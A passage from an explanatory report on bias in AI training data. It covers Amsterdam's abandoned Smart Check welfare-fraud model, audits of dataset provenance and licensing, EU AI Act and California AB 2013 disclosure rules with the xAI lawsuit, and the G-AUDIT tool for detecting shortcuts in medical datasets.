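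In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being clearly better at finding the right ones. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

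The city's own account is more favourable. According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that the city had altered the figures it supplied, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

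### Why did the bias change direction?

The cutoff was probably too low. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and positive cases were far more common in its training records than among ordinary applicants. A low cutoff would explain the extra investigations, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher one could have prevented them. But a low cutoff doesn't readily explain why the errors moved from one group to another.

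Another possibility is that reweighting overcorrected. The city calculated its weights from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. If the nationalities differed less among the new applicants than among those people, the weights would have lowered non-Western applicants' scores too far. Nationality also wasn't an input to the model, so the weights could only change how it used the other 15 facts. That could have moved women's scores as well, though the city never tried to correct for gender. There is some evidence of such a side effect in the earlier data, where reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

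Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could easily produce a misleading gap.

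Finally, "wrongly flagged" meant that an employee found nothing worth investigating. If staff judged some groups more strictly than others, the measured bias would partly reflect their judgement. The published totals are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

### Which groups should a city check?

Smart Check also shows that developers may still need sensitive data even when they leave it out of the model. The city needed applicants' nationalities to calculate the weights and their gender to discover the bias against women. Many companies don't have such data, and people may have good reasons not to provide it. The categories can also be crude. Ktena and colleagues warn that records with only two genders leave out non-binary people, and that a common scale for skin tone is less accurate for darker skin.

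Even with the data, developers must choose which groups to compare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group. Dividing applicants by two sexes, two nationality groups, whether they have children, and three age bands makes 24 groups. If Amsterdam's 1,600 pilot applications were spread evenly, each group would have about 67 applications, enough to detect only a very large gap.

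### Should the system exist at all?

De Zwart mainly objected that better data could not make Smart Check acceptable. He doubted that a city should use records of past behaviour to predict what its residents will do. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, also opposed the project, arguing that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by dropping some variables, including age, but went ahead with the pilot even though the council had advised it to stop.

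Better data can increase the harm if the system's purpose is the problem. A face recognition system that works equally well for everyone makes fewer false matches, but it is also better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. This would use the same kind of data to help people get money, although a biased model could still overlook some of them.

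Supporters of Smart Check point out that abandoning it did not end the bias. The city's tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and they now do the screening again. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. That is a fair question about the decision to stop the pilot, but it doesn't address de Zwart's objection, which would apply even to a model with no measurable gaps. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

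## Can outsiders find out where a system's data came from?

Journalists could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam gave them the system's code and summary figures. For most systems, outsiders have only what the developer chooses or is required to publish, and the developer may not know where all of the data came from.

### How the trail gets lost

Many datasets consist of other datasets. Suppose a researcher collects forum posts and publishes them with a licence and a description of who wrote them. Someone else merges the posts with dozens of other datasets, converts everything to one format and uploads the result under a new licence. A third person adds that collection to a larger one. Unless the second and third people both copy the original description, a developer who downloads the final collection gets the posts without the information about who wrote them.

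*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the history of 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, such as teaching a language model to follow instructions. One collection, Flan, combined 450 datasets. The researchers searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites for the licence that each dataset's creators originally chose. They ignored licences that covered only the accompanying code.

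On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. The researchers reduced that share to 30% by searching for the missing licences, so in many cases the information existed but was not listed with the data. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the datasets' authors intended, often a more permissive one.

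A licence is one of the easier facts to recover because an auditor can look it up years later, though it contains no information about bias. The age or first language of an anonymous forum user is hard to work out.

Developers also have reasons to leave their sources vague. Mahari and colleagues mention the effort of crediting so many sources and the growing scrutiny over copyright. A company that lists every book and website it used makes it easier for copyright holders to sue.

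### Sources, languages and countries

The Data Provenance Initiative later extended its audit to speech and video. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. The text datasets were again for the later stages of training, not the huge web crawls that language models are first trained on. In the table, "data" means tokens of text or hours of recordings.

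| Measure | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets licensed only for non-commercial or academic use | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Data with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Datasets with no documented licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Data from North American and European organisations | 93% | 61% | 60% |
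| Gini coefficient for creators' countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The second and third rows differ so much because a dataset's licence often leaves out the conditions attached to its sources. Much of the restricted text came from OpenAI's models, whose terms limit using their output to build competing products. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video, and its terms forbid outsiders from crawling it.

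The move to YouTube also limits what anyone can know about the speakers. Before 2018, speech datasets came mainly from phone calls, audiobooks and people recruited to make recordings. Researchers who recruit speakers can ask about their age, accent and first language, but a scraped video doesn't normally come with those details.

The Gini coefficient in the last row measures how unevenly countries contribute. If country $i$ contributes an amount $x_i$, there are $n$ countries and the average contribution is $\bar{x}$, then

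$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

If ten countries contribute equally, $G$ is 0. If one of the ten contributes everything, $G$ is 0.9.

The number of countries producing datasets has risen every year and reached 67, but the Gini coefficients, which measure how unevenly the data is distributed among countries, have not changed significantly since 2013. A country is counted as soon as it produces one dataset, even if that dataset is too small to have much effect on the biggest producers' shares. African and South American organisations still account for less than 0.2% of the data of each type. The datasets cover 608 languages, but when language balance is also measured by Gini coefficient, only the balance between language families in text has improved.

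The country figures show where the organisations that built the datasets are based, not where the people in the datasets come from. An American university can publish recordings of Nigerian speakers, and a YouTube collection made in one country can include voices from many countries. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that private datasets, which an audit of public data can't examine, may fill some of the gaps.

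### What documentation records

The datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed would preserve many of these facts. Besides composition and collection, they cover a dataset's purpose, processing, suitable uses, distributors and maintainers. Bender and Friedman's data statements, a similar 2018 proposal for language data, also include the demographics of the speakers and of the people who labelled the text.

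People have to write these documents by hand, and a developer who trains on 450 datasets would have to combine 450 of them. Mahari and colleagues therefore put their records into a searchable database, the Data Provenance Explorer. A developer can filter it by licence and download the results, along with an automatically generated summary called a Data Provenance Card. The database lists each dataset's languages, tasks, topics, sources, creators, dates and licences. GPT-4 identified the topics from 100 sampled examples per dataset.

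The database has no fields for the age, gender or race of the speakers or annotators. It makes documentation practical for large collections, but it leaves out much of what someone would need to look for representation bias.

There is little evidence that documentation changes what developers do. The Initiative's audits measured how often information was missing, but not whether developers who had it chose different data or built fairer models. A good test would give similar teams the same dataset, provide a datasheet to only some of them, and compare the models they built. Commercial face software improved after *Gender Shades* reported its error rates, but that is evidence for testing products rather than documenting data.

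### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, welfare and medicine. Their developers will have to manage "data collection processes and the origin of data" (reproduced by activeMind.legal) and examine the data for harmful biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The Act's preamble adds that the data should have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), so developers would need to compare their training data with that population.

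These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

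A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

The public cannot use Article 10 to find out which groups are under-represented in a system's training data. Developers must give their technical documentation to national authorities and the bodies that certify products, but they don't have to publish it. Agencies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request it through the authority that supervises the market. Such an agency might discover that a hiring tool was trained on data from very few older applicants, but the applicants would not know.

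### Public summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic

Article 53 of the same Act does require publication, but only from companies that offer general-purpose models. The obligation has applied since August 2025 and is enforceable from August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone it.

The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, described earlier, list much the same kinds of source, except that Anthropic adds physical texts. These could include work by writers who never published online, but readers can't identify those writers from the category alone. OpenAI names the models that generated its synthetic data, so readers can trace some of it back to Common Crawl.

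Neither company has to disclose its exact mix. Private datasets could make up 1% of one model's training data and 30% of the other's, and the two lists of categories would look the same. The categories also describe how a company got its data but not whom the data is about. Researchers have examined datasets made from Common Crawl, so a reader can infer that a model trained on it probably saw little African American English. But the reader can't tell from the categories how much remained after the company's own filtering, or how much the company bought to fill the gap.

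### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports. A developer can address all of these without counting the people in the data. The law therefore gives readers clues about under-representation, such as a reliance on English-language forums, but no direct measure of it.

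Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also claims that the law violates its constitutional rights, including free speech, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains.

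In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law, AB 2013, during xAI's lawsuit because the company had not shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). He did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

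### Auditing data with no known history

When nobody knows a dataset's history, an auditor who has the data can still look for traces of it. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026, Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration presented G-AUDIT, a tool for doing this with medical data. It looks for shortcuts, which are irrelevant patterns that a model can use to predict the label.

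The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on both sets can learn to associate rulers with cancer, which won't help it with a phone photograph that has no ruler.

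Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of the picture. The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of the pictures show cancer, and a ruler appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.72 bits for someone who knows whether there is a ruler, so the utility is 0.28 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and the number of categories.)

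The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can recognise the attribute from the picture. The researchers train a separate model to guess the attribute and test it on pictures it hasn't seen. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

They tried this on a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures, leaving out those with missing information. The table shows some of the results.

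| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Resizing all images to the same size did not remove these traces. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to cancer in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. At the strength of the real attributes, this worst case lowered AUC by about 0.2.

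They also examined doctors' notes labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty revealed more about the label than the patient's race or sex did. But specialty can be a proxy for race or sex. In this dataset, about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, and all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female.

A low score doesn't mean that a group is well represented. Suppose 98% of patients have light skin, and cancer is equally common among light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. Skin colour then doesn't help predict the label, so its utility is zero, even though the model has very few dark-skinned patients to learn from. The zero in the table therefore doesn't rule out severe representation bias, and an auditor would have to count the groups separately. The tool also can't score unrecorded attributes or check whether a doctor's diagnosis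 was correct.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

G-AUDIT needs the data itself, which outsiders often can't get. The skin pictures are public, but the doctors' notes contain identifiable information, so the researchers can't share them outside their team. They plan to release the code, which other hospitals could run on their own notes.

European law creates a similar problem. Since July 2026, the Omnibus has let a wider range of developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do this only when other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules protect the people in the data but prevent outsiders from repeating the developer's count of each group. Publishing only the totals for each group would avoid most of the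 privacy risk, except where a group is so small that someone could identify its members.

The case for trade secrecy is strongest for the exact sources, amounts and filters a developer used, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for group totals, because knowing that 2% of a speech dataset comes from Nigerian speakers, for example, wouldn't help a rival rebuild it. CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. The Knight Institute argues in a brief supporting disclosure, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that people need information about training data to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

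Disclosure can also create security risks. An attacker who knows which small websites a model learns from could plant misleading text on them, and a welfare applicant who knows which facts a fraud model uses could hide those facts. These are reasons to withhold some details, but they hardly apply to the share of a dataset that comes from each country or age group.

A harder obstacle is that many developers don't have those totals, because nobody recorded the age or ethnicity of most people whose writing ended up in a web crawl. Developers could estimate them with software, but the program that labelled dialects in C4 misclassified lists of search terms as African American English, so even a precise published estimate could be wrong.
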